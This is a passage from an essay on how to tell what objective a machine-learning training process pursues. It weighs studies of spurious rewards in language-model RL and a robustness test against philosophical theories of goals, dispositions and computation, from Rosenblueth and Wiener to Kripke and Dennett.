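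Some of the gain may have come from the model getting used to the chat format rather than from better reasoning or memory. Wu and colleagues found that the standard format made the untrained model do much worse, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern after comparing the starting accuracies reported in several studies, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations. If a model's starting score is too low, almost any training that gets it used to the format will look effective.

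To remove the effect of memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on another 300. Exact answers were too rare for a right-or-wrong reward, so they gave partial credit for close answers. Only true rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these mostly disappeared on the longer problems. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into the model's earlier training data.

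Chen and colleagues disagree, because they saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. In one run without clipping, a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the questions, didn't improve in the same way, which suggests contamination isn't enough to produce the gains. The gains could still depend on contamination, because Chen and colleagues note that the original Llama and the stronger model both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

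*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside Qwen models and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes part of what is in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

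### When the reward carries information

A random reward shows what training does when the reward carries no information. To test whether training follows a reward that does, we need to compare rewards that favor different behavior. Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward is a weak version of this test. The wrong answers came from the model itself, and many were close to the right ones, so a model could have become better at both earning that reward and solving the problems. They also report accuracy on MATH-500, which doesn't show whether the stated reward rose.

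A reversed reward is a clearer test. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones on their new arithmetic problems, performance quickly collapsed, as expected if training raises the stated reward. Shao and colleagues also rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and within 20 steps more than 99 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code. The stated reward can account for both results, which neither mathematical accuracy nor a tendency to keep old habits can do.

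The reward also mattered when it worked against a model's habits. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but it was right only 21 percent of the time with code, compared with 40 percent without. The format and incorrect rewards made the model worse. When Shao and colleagues gave those rewards only to answers without code, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 points with the incorrect reward.

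## Is this how goals are attributed to animals and machines?

Researchers can also find out what an animal is after by changing a reward and seeing whether its behavior follows, for example by moving food and watching where the animal goes. In the 1940s, engineers and philosophers began to build a general theory of goals on observations like this. According to the theory, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and corrects for disturbances on the way. This criterion is close to the robustness test, and most of the objections philosophers have raised against the theory since 1950 also apply to the test.

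Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes in their own right. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but not a clock, because a clock's movement has no particular final state. The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that its current error relative to the goal controls what it does next. Gradient descent fits this description. With a squared loss and one training example, each step is proportional to the current prediction error and is zero when the prediction is right.

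### Plasticity and persistence

Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel described this pattern of behavior more generally in their work on goals in biology. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sums up their theory in two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. A falcon meets both conditions, since it will make its way to its prey from anywhere in a field and will change its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Neither condition refers to a desire or a purpose, so the theory seemed able to explain goals in purely mechanical terms.

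Nagel made persistence more exact by looking at a system's parts. Suppose a change in one part would take the system out of its goal state if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel counted the system as goal-directed if the other parts then change in a way that restores the goal state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of mammals' blood, which stays about 90 percent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release it.

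Training can behave the same way. In the earlier example with minima along ab = 3/4, suppose a run has settled with both weights at about 0.87. If someone raises a to 1.2 and leaves b alone, the product is too large. Gradient flow then lowers a to about 1.08 and b to about 0.69, which brings the product back to 3/4.

Plasticity corresponds to varying the starting weights. According to Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024), Braithwaite's different starting positions included different environments, so plasticity also covers changes of data. The goal must then be a rule, like "catch the prey, wherever it is", rather than a fixed location. Persistence corresponds to overwriting the weights mid-run and to varying the seed, since each order of the data pushes the weights off course in a different way.

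Reaching a goal from every starting point doesn't show that a system is directed toward it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, point out that on a line or a plane, even an aimless walk eventually reaches any given place unless something blocks or repels it. Guess and check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data, succeeds in the same way, although each guess is independent of the last. Lee and McShea therefore measure plasticity by how much longer a system's path is than the direct route to the goal, and persistence by how much more often than chance the system moves toward the goal after a disturbance. They tried both measures on bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient.

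Pass rates need a similar correction for chance. A quantity unrelated to training might well end lower than it began in half of all runs. The 50 percent pass rate for x in the double well is therefore no evidence that training minimizes x, and the 75 percent for (x − 1)² is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Goals that are never reached

Goal-directed systems often fail. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. If the door never opens, the dog doesn't get out by any route, but getting out still seems to be the point of the pawing. People have also searched for the philosopher's stone, which they couldn't have reached by any route. The theory seems unable to account for such cases. Nissen, another critic, called Braithwaite's version a theory of "trial and success".

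Training runs fail in this way too. Harris's optimizer B ended in the shallower of two valleys, and many networks never get close to zero loss. If having a goal required reaching it, none of these runs would have been minimizing the loss. The robustness test avoids this problem because it depends on whether a quantity falls, and a run can lower the loss throughout without reaching the lowest possible value.

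Scheffler considered a similar concession, that a system need not reach its goal, and saw that it leads to another problem. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, the crouching is consistent with trying to catch a mouse, but also with trying to catch a bird. The double-well run from 1.5 presented the same difficulty because four quantities fell.

Defenders of the theory couldn't appeal to what the cat intends, because an intention is a kind of goal, and they wanted to explain goals without presupposing any. The intentions of a machine's designer don't help either, since, as Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950, a weapon might home in on people its designer never meant to harm. In training, appealing to the designer would mean asking the programmer what the loss is, and the robustness test is supposed to check that answer.

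### What would the cat have done?

The obvious remedy, as Woodfield and others saw, is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. For example, a cat waiting at a mouse hole would have chased a mouse if one had come out. Sommerhoff and Nagel had sometimes written in these terms. The robustness test similarly involves considering which quantities would fall in other training runs, as well as which fell in the one observed.

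But Scheffler had already noticed that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. So the fact that it would go for a mouse if one appeared is not enough to show that it was after a mouse. Offering the cat a mouse and cream together would show which it prefers, but not why it was crouching.

Similarly, a training program that fits true labels would have fitted random ones if given them, but it doesn't follow that the actual run was reducing the error on random labels. An objective rule handles this case, because the run lowers the error on whatever labels it gets. The equivalent for the cat would be a goal such as "catch whatever food appears". That goal fits all the counterfactuals but leaves out Scheffler's assumption that the cat was waiting for a mouse in particular. The omission matters less for training, because there is little reason to think that a run has a more specific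 aim than the rule describes.

### Finks, antidotes and mimickers

Tugby's main argument is that counterfactual theories of goals face the same problems as counterfactual theories of dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. On the simplest theory, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. From the 1990s on, philosophers found several kinds of counterexample to such theories, and Tugby shows that critics of counterfactual theories of goals had often described similar cases earlier.

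C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the claim that a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. He imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that switches off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until the conductor touches it, but no current would flow. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Nissen described a similar case in 1981, in which a person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

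An invented training program shows how a fink could make the robustness test give a wrong result. The program runs gradient descent in the double well with a learning rate of 0.1, but if the loss jumps by more than 0.1 in one step, it switches to an optimizer that climbs the loss. In a run from 1.5 the loss only falls, so the rule never applies and every step is the same as in ordinary gradient descent. Suppose we then test for persistence by moving the weight from 1 back to 1.5. The loss jumps from 0 to 0.391, the program switches optimizers, and the weight grows without limit. Our disturbance has removed the tendency we were testing for. New runs from anywhere between −2 and 2 would still pass, because the loss never jumps in them.

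Bird's counterexample leaves the object itself unchanged. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. Philosophers call this kind of interference an antidote. Tugby applies the idea to goals by adapting Ehring's example of a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its prey instead of killing it. If the bird misses because the prey's unusual shadows disorient it, the shadows are an antidote to its goal of killing.

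In training, an excessive learning rate can have the same effect as the boron rods. In the earlier double-well run with η = 1.2, every step moves the weight toward the well but overshoots, so the weight never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that steers toward a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, it turns back even harder, so its swings grow and it misses the light. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. We would still say that these patients are trying to drink. The comparison with training holds only if the learning rate is a condition the process runs under rather than part of the process.

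David Lewis described a case in which the counterfactual is true but the disposition is missing. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but striking it makes a noise that annoys the nearby Hater of Styrofoam, who tears the dish apart. So the dish would break if struck. Philosophers call cases like this mimickers. Tugby suggests that Scheffler's cream is one too, because the cat would behave as if cream had been its goal all along. The bird of prey can also be a mimicker, since it always behaves as if it only wanted to wound.

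We can build a mimicker for training by storing an extra number, z, among the weights. The network's predictions don't depend on z, so the slope of the loss with respect to z is zero and gradient descent never changes it. But a separate monitoring script multiplies z by 0.99 every time the loss falls. Then z² falls whenever the loss does, whatever the starting weights, data or seed, so z² passes the test at least as often as the loss does. But the script is only reacting to the loss, as the Hater of Styrofoam reacts to the noise.

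*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) offers a way to rule out some by-products of this kind as goals. It defines a goal as a state that a system has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach. By this definition, a rat that always defecates after eating would seem to have defecation as a goal too. But an experimenter could prevent the defecation and see that the rat still reaches the food. Deleting the script would likewise show that the loss can fall without z².

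Some by-products can't be removed, such as the food's tiny gravitational pull on the rat. Kodaj treats these as background conditions, which would be there whatever the rat did, though he admits the exact solution is far from obvious. His answer doesn't help with L + ε‖∇L‖². Nobody can separate this sum from the loss, and it isn't a background condition, since it falls because training moves the weights downhill.

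### Can the counterfactuals be repaired?

Woodfield's wording already included the proviso that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. But nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the claim trivially means that the system would succeed unless something stopped it. Discarding training runs as abnormal because the loss rose is circular for the same reason.

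Lewis had a more precise repair for finks. A fink generally works by changing the object itself, so he required the object to keep the internal property that underlies the disposition long enough for the effect to appear. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat would catch the mouse if it kept certain psychological and physical properties. It is difficult to specify these properties without mentioning the goal of catching the mouse, which would make the definition circular.

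Training is easier in this respect. For the program with the special rule, the relevant property is the update that replaces x with x − 0.1(x³ − x), which we can state without mentioning a goal. If the program had kept using this update after the disturbance, the loss would have fallen again, so Lewis's condition gives the right answer. But the special rule is also part of the program, and if we count it as part of the training process, the process was disposed to climb after a jump and the counterfactual test needs no correction. Lewis's condition therefore works only once we have decided what belongs to the process. It also doesn't help with antidotes or mimickers, which leave the object's internal properties unchanged.

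Manley and Wasserman's proposal is the closest of these to the robustness test. As Tugby reports, they hold that a thing has a disposition if it would show the effect in a "suitable proportion" of the relevant cases. A glass can then be fragile even if it would survive some falls, and finks and antidotes are not counterexamples as long as they are rare. A pass rate is such a proportion, with the runs in the variation set as the cases.

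But it is hard to say what proportion is suitable. With starting weights drawn evenly between −2 and 2 in the double well, a threshold of 70 percent would count the loss, (x − 1)² and the size of the slope as objectives. Of these three, only the loss would meet a threshold of 100 percent, but a single run with an excessive learning rate would then eliminate it too. We could avoid choosing a threshold by picking the candidate with the highest pass rate, but we would still have to choose the runs. For example, if the monitoring script is present in every run, z² does as well as the loss.

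Tugby mentions that Vetter has raised a worry about triviality, and a worry of this kind arises for pass rates. Since a run's inputs are all fixed, arithmetic determines whether a quantity falls in it, and "would fall" adds nothing to "falls". The pass rate then only summarizes a list of runs, and someone could choose the list to get the answer they wanted. But the list can still be informative for training, because researchers can fix it in advance and then carry out the runs to get the results. They can't do this with a cat, because they can't return it to exactly the same state for each trial.

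Another way to identify a goal that was never reached is to look for a representation of it inside the system. According to Adams, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the thermostat's target temperature. In *Teleology*, Tugby doubts that anything so simple can literally represent a goal. A training program's code contains the objective that the programmer wrote down, but that objective is not a reliable guide to what training does. In one of Nota and Thomas's examples, the update drove the stated reward toward its lowest possible value.

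### Do goals explain the counterfactuals?

Tugby thinks these difficulties are a reason to consider reversing the order of explanation. On this view, goal-directedness is a real property of a system, which philosophers call a power, and the counterfactuals are true because the system has it. A power is directed at an outcome even if the outcome never happens, so unreached goals are no longer a puzzle. Finks, antidotes and mimickers are cases where the counterfactuals are misleading evidence about a goal. Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that a counterfactual theory is impossible, and he is unsure whether powers can account for goals that nothing could achieve.

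Tugby takes one version of the view from Kroll, who holds that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. The condition "without interruption" resembles Woodfield's proviso about obstacles, but after the reversal it no longer makes the account circular, because Kroll is describing a consequence of being directed at an end, not defining it.

If Tugby is right, a high pass rate is evidence that training has a certain objective, but the pass rate isn't what gives training that objective. This would explain how z² could match the loss in every run without being an objective. However, it would not help us choose between the loss and (|x| − 1)² in the double well. The formula for gradient flow already explains why both fall from every starting point. Adding a power directed at one of them wouldn't change any prediction, so no set of runs could show which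 power to add.

Kodaj distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness that talk of powers conflates. In the ordinary kind, a system's plastic and persistent disposition can result entirely from the properties of its parts. He reserves the label "spooky teleology" for dispositions that don't reduce to such properties. Gradient descent can have a goal in the ordinary sense, but not in the spooky one, because its behavior follows from the arithmetic of its steps.

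### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if someone nudges it. It therefore seems plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal. Gradient flow moves the weights in training much as gravity would move a marble through thick syrup, faster where the slope is steeper. If the marble has no goal, the same pattern of movement can't be enough to give training one.

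Nagel wanted to exclude the marble, because otherwise nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the term would be useless. He required the variables that govern a system to be independent of each other. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady by controlling the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Only the engine's design connects arm position to speed, whereas the laws of motion alone connect the forces on the marble. Training seems to meet Nagel's condition, since only the program, not a law of nature, connects a network's weights to its training data.

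Bedau tried several readings of the condition and found that none of them works:

- If a system only needs to depend on two independent variables, then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band has a goal, because its movement depends on both gravity and the temperature, which changes the length of the band.
- If two independent forces must restore the system, then a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has a goal.
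- If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer count, because each responds only to the amount of water in the blood.
- If the balance must depend on the system's structure and not just on laws of nature, the marble gets back in, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance.

Bedau blames these failures on defining goals without mentioning value. But a person can have a pointless goal, such as counting the blades of grass in a garden, which is Kodaj's example. It is also hard to see how a low training loss could be good for the program, though it is good for the programmer.

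Kodaj denies that the marble is persistent. If someone puts barriers on the inside of the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind one, whereas a hungry rat in a maze would find a way around. By this standard, gradient descent is more like the marble than the rat. It persistently lowers the loss and returns to the bottom of the valley it is in, but it doesn't persist in looking for the lowest valley, as Harris's optimizer B showed.

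The alternative is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, much as Flint's definition of an optimizing system includes a ball rolling into a valley. In *Teleology*, Tugby raises the possibility that the marble is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile, since it returns only from positions inside the bowl. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, is also willing to count the marble as goal-directed. In his field theory, a goal-directed system moves within a larger physical structure, a field, that steers it from wherever it is. The earth's magnetic field, for example, guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched. McShea treats plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

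McShea argues that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed in evolution, such as the increase in body size, would count as goal-directed to some degree. One of his smaller examples is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. It colonized the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and its descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. After the island re-emerged, the same species colonized it again, and its descendants also became flightless. McShea sees the island's ecology as a field that steered the birds to the same outcome twice, without any intention. He adds that such outcomes are not inevitable.

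A loss landscape resembles a field, because it gives a direction at almost every setting of the weights and usually stays the same while the weights move. But it is a mathematical object, and McShea requires fields to be physical. The weights also don't move through physical space, but Lee and McShea allow for this. They count a house's temperature as goal-directed when a thermostat controls it, although the temperature only moves up and down a scale.

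McShea doesn't count a steady trend as goal-directed if it results purely from mathematics, geometry or probability. By this standard, we could dismiss −‖v‖ even if it passed every variation, because its decrease under plain gradient descent is purely geometric. The standard doesn't rule out (|x| − 1)² or L + ε‖∇L‖², which, like the loss, decrease because the weights follow the slope of the landscape.

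## Can runs that never happened settle what the actual run was doing?

Suppose we record every move that gradient descent makes in the double well, starting from 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. We write a second program, the replay, which doesn't use the loss and adds the recorded moves to whatever weight it starts with. From 1.5, both programs take the same steps to 1. From 0.9, gradient descent moves up to 1, but the replay moves down to 0.4 and the loss rises from 0.009 to 0.176. Every recorded move lowers x, so x falls in every run of the replay. By the robustness test, gradient descent therefore minimizes the loss and the replay minimizes x, even if each program only runs once, from 1.5.

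This seems right, since the replay never uses the loss. But one might object that a run is a particular series of events, and that facts about other possible runs can't change what was going on in it. Philosophers have argued over a very similar objection in debates about when a physical object is carrying out a computation.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any object carries out every computation of a simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it slightly. We can label all its states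 in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. With these labels the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same labeling method works for any automaton that takes no input.

Putnam's labels resemble the functions one can invent to decrease over a single training run. In both cases, someone looks at one history and constructs a description to fit it.

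Chalmers replied that carrying out a computation takes more than matching one history, and Putnam's labels cover only the states that occurred. Under slightly different conditions, the rock might have gone from an A state to something other than a B state. If the automaton also has a state C that always leads to D, some possible states of the rock must count as C, and the rock would have to move to D if it were in any of them.

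This requirement is weaker than it looks, as Chalmers himself showed. Suppose an object contains a clock, which always steps through the same sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states with the states the automaton actually goes through. For any automaton states left over, we use the clock's states with the dial at 2, 3 and so on. Every claim of the form "if it were in this state, it would move to that one" is now true, although the object is only a clock with a dial.

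Training can contain a clock too, such as the length of v in a weight-normalized network, which grows at every step of plain gradient descent. Chalmers's remedy is to consider automata with inputs, whose next state depends on what they receive. A clock can't imitate these, because it does the same thing whatever the input. The equivalent for training is the retargeting check, which exposed −‖v‖ for the same reason.

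Chalmers's definition for automata with inputs still allows odd cases. If a machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and has a dial and a memory that records every input, then by this definition it also runs a program that checks whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way. Chalmers therefore proposed automata whose states have several components. Each component must match a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another in the way the automaton specifies. Shagrir argues that even this doesn't guarantee a unique description, because a system could satisfy theories like Chalmers's for several complex automata at once. Similarly, the loss L and its rival L + ε‖∇L‖² can both fall in all the same runs.

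### Can machinery that never moves matter?

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) had already raised a problem for any requirement about what a machine would have done in other circumstances. He imagines a machine, Klara, that runs a program by filling and emptying a row of water troughs. He then designs a simpler machine, Olympia, to reproduce one particular run. Its arm travels along the troughs and fills or empties them in the order Klara would have. The arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, so it only replays the run.

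Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and chains the float to a jammed copy of Klara. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move and release the copy, which would take over at the right step. Olympia would now do what Klara would do on any input. But in the run that Maudlin designed Olympia for, the floats stay still and the copies do nothing.

Suppose someone now hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. The copies would jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer counts as running the program. If running the program is what makes a machine conscious, the metal has ended Olympia's consciousness without touching any part of the machine. Maudlin rejects this because he thinks an experience such as a toothache depends only on the physical activity at the time. He compares the idle copies to pins in a pinball machine that the ball never goes near.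 Removing those pins could change the ball's path after a different launch, but not its path on this one.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a robot that looks at a red square while its input stays fixed. Someone deletes the parts of its program that this input never triggers, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence of states is left. If the original robot experiences red and the final version doesn't, the experience must change at some deletion, even though each deletion removes only code that was never going to run.

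Chalmers objected that the last robot has lost its sensitivity to input. Bishop answered that a camera fault could make the first robot insensitive too, by leaving a red square permanently in its image memory. He argued that this shouldn't affect the robot's experience. His answer isn't decisive, because the faulty robot would still respond if the image in its memory changed. Chalmers had already made much the same point about people whose senses have stopped working, who would still respond if something stimulated the visual parts of their brains.

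### Does the objection apply to objectives?

We can build a version of Olympia for the double well by giving the replay a backup. At every step, the program compares the weight and the data with the recording, and if either differs, it switches to ordinary gradient descent. In the run from 1.5, it never computes a slope. From any other starting point, it runs gradient descent from the first step, so the loss passes the robustness test as it does for gradient descent itself. If the backup contained a bug that made it crash, the loss would fail the test because every run from another starting point would crash, but the run from 1.5 would be unchanged.

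Maudlin and Bishop were arguing about consciousness, and their objection assumes that an experience is complete while it is happening. The objective of a training process doesn't have to be complete in that way. "This program lowers the loss" describes what the program does in general, much as "this glass is fragile" describes more than the glass's history, so unused code can be relevant to it. Maudlin acknowledges that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than toothaches, which makes it easier to hold that they depend on idle parts. The working backup and the broken one also differ physically, in their stored code.

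However, another of Maudlin's arguments applies better to training. Even a capacity like intelligence shows itself in particular acts. If running a certain program is what makes a machine intelligent, Olympia solves a problem intelligently without the pieces of metal and stupidly with them, although it goes through the same motions both times. We can similarly ask what explains the particular run from 1.5. In the replay with a backup, the recorded moves explain it. The robustness test misses this because it can't distinguish the replay with a backup from gradient descent.

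*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Maudlin's machine Olympia isn't really computing, because in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, instead proposes that computing depends only on changes in the material that does the computing, so idle structure isn't needed. If we applied the requirement of an active cause to training, a quantity would count as the objective of a single run only if its slope helped to produce the steps. We could check this by looking at which parts of the code ran.

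This requirement would also favor L over L + ε‖∇L‖², since ordinary gradient descent computes only the slope of L. But it would exclude every implicit regularizer without a test, even one that training reliably keeps low, because the program never computes its slope. So it is better to treat what the program computes and what training lowers as separate questions.

In real training, the code that computes the slope runs at every step, and the idle parts are usually safeguards. Suppose a program caps the size of the slope at 2. In the double-well run from 1.5, the slope never exceeds 1.875, so the cap has no effect. From 6, a run without the cap jumps to −15 and then diverges, while a run with it moves down by 0.2 at a time until the slope falls below 2, and then settles at 1. This idle code affects the range of starting points from which the loss passes the test, but it doesn't make some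 other quantity the objective.

### Errors or a different objective?

Without the cap, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 diverges from any start farther than about 4.58 from zero. From 5, for example, the weight jumps to −7 and the loss rises from 144 to 576. We can define a function Q that equals L up to this boundary and −L beyond it. Q falls at every step from any start where the weight moves, except at the boundary, where the weight jumps back and forth forever. Q therefore does better than L on the robustness test. We could describe the runs from beyond 4.58 as failing to minimize L or as minimizing Q.

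Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states when he considers dismissing Putnam's labels as contrived. The same doubt applies to dismissing Q as contrived.

Saul Kripke raised a puzzle of this kind about arithmetic in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers below 57, and a skeptic asks why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. Perhaps by "plus" you always meant "quus". Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that quus gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise, so your past answers fit both meanings.

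Kripke had two objections to the reply that you would have said 125 if anyone had asked, which Guardo summarizes in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*. Our dispositions cover only finitely many sums, and some of us are disposed to make mistakes. If what you would say determined what you meant, someone who tends to forget to carry the one would be computing an unusual function correctly rather than adding wrongly. In the same way, the failures of gradient descent count as successes under Q.

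Kripke made a similar argument about machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) describes in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as giving the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. No machine will ever receive a number that large, so it is unclear what makes a calculator a multiplier and not a nultiplier. Saying that it would give the product if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle this, because whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running, which is what we were trying to determine. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) credits the philosopher Jeff Buechner with the point that counterfactuals can't help here because they presuppose the answer.

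Burgess says we rarely notice this problem because people design machines with definite intentions, and that the problem would be obvious if a machine had fallen from the sky. Training programs have designers too, and the programmer would certainly call the run from 5 a failure. But Burgess distinguishes a thing's activity from its purpose, and the programmer's intentions settle only the program's purpose. The robustness test is about the program's activity, and nothing went wrong there, since the computer carried out every step as written. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues more generally that there are hardware problems and programming errors, but no distinct kind of computational malfunction.

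According to Guardo, the most popular reply to Kripke is that his argument works only against the most naive dispositional theories. A better theory might consider what would happen under ideal conditions, as long as we can describe those conditions without mentioning the function we are trying to identify. We can do this for training, where the ideal is to take very short steps because the slope is a good guide to the landscape only near the current weight. Runs start to diverge at a boundary of √(1 + 2/η), where η is the learning rate. The boundary is 4.58 for a learning rate of 0.1 and about 14.2 for 0.01, and it moves out without limit as the steps shrink. If Q keeps its boundary at 4.58, it fails for runs with shorter steps that start beyond that point. If its boundary moves with the learning rate, Q becomes the same function as L.

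Being finite is also less of a problem for training than for people. Nobody can run gradient descent from every possible set of weights, but the same short formula produces every step, so we can work out what it would do from weights no one will ever try. Stabler (1987) likewise argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of physical computing needs only a minor addition to answer Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular.

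The reply is enough to reject Q, but taking short steps also removes the gradient penalty that Barrett and Dherin found. Someone who thinks training really minimizes the modified loss would say that the ideal conditions leave out part of the process. Short steps also don't help us choose between L and the squared distance to the nearest well.

### Is there a fact to find?

There may be no fact about which of these candidates is the true objective. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about goals report objective facts, reflect a human tendency to see purposes everywhere, or are useful without being literally true. He notes that many different goals usually fit a system's actual behavior. He says hypothetical behavior may help to choose among them, but he thinks it is better to look inside the system. In his view, the best case for objective goals would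 be that all goal-directed systems contain a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

The code that computes the slope of the loss is arguably such a representation. If that code gives training its objective, a pass rate is only evidence of the objective, and someone could overrule it by inspecting the program, as with the replay and its backup. Sharpness and the gradient norm could then never be objectives of ordinary training, because nothing in the program represents them.

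Okasha also gives reasons to think that we project goals onto nature. Growing embryos, migrating salmon and engines may have little in common except that they reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances, and knowing how one works doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see intentions where there are none. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see, though they seem to plan detours to their prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight. If objectives are projections too, the robustness test still measures something real, because whether the loss falls doesn't depend on what we call it. But calling the loss "the true objective" would add no information to the test results.

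A description can also be useful without being literally true. Evolutionary biologists often explain behavior by saying what an animal wants, and Okasha defends this practice when an organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all evolved to serve one overall goal. The practice fails for an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The parasite needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that all the ant's behavior served its own survival would not understand what it was doing.

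AdamW similarly lacks a single goal when a run starts with weights outside its limit, because weight decay and the loss gradient can then push the weights in opposite directions. If we treat objectives as useful fictions, a low pass rate suggests that it is no longer useful to describe training as pursuing a single goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a position between realism and projection. Okasha reports that Dennett sees no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it, and that he judges a description in terms of goals by whether it helps us study the system. But Dennett doesn't think such descriptions are arbitrary, because they can pick out what he calls real patterns. A pattern is real in this sense if it lets us describe what happens more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description is sometimes wrong. "Training lowers the average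 error on whatever labels it receives" is a good example, since this one short sentence lets us predict the results of runs on both true and random labels.

On this view, a pass rate measures how accurate a description is, and we have to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Q is more accurate than L, but it needs an extra clause about a boundary that moves with the learning rate. The clause is hardly worth adding if nobody starts a run from beyond the boundary. Dennett also accepts that two patterns can fit the same behavior about equally well, with no deeper fact about which is right. L and the modified loss may be such a pair, since L is simpler but the modified loss predicts the path of the weights better when the steps are small.
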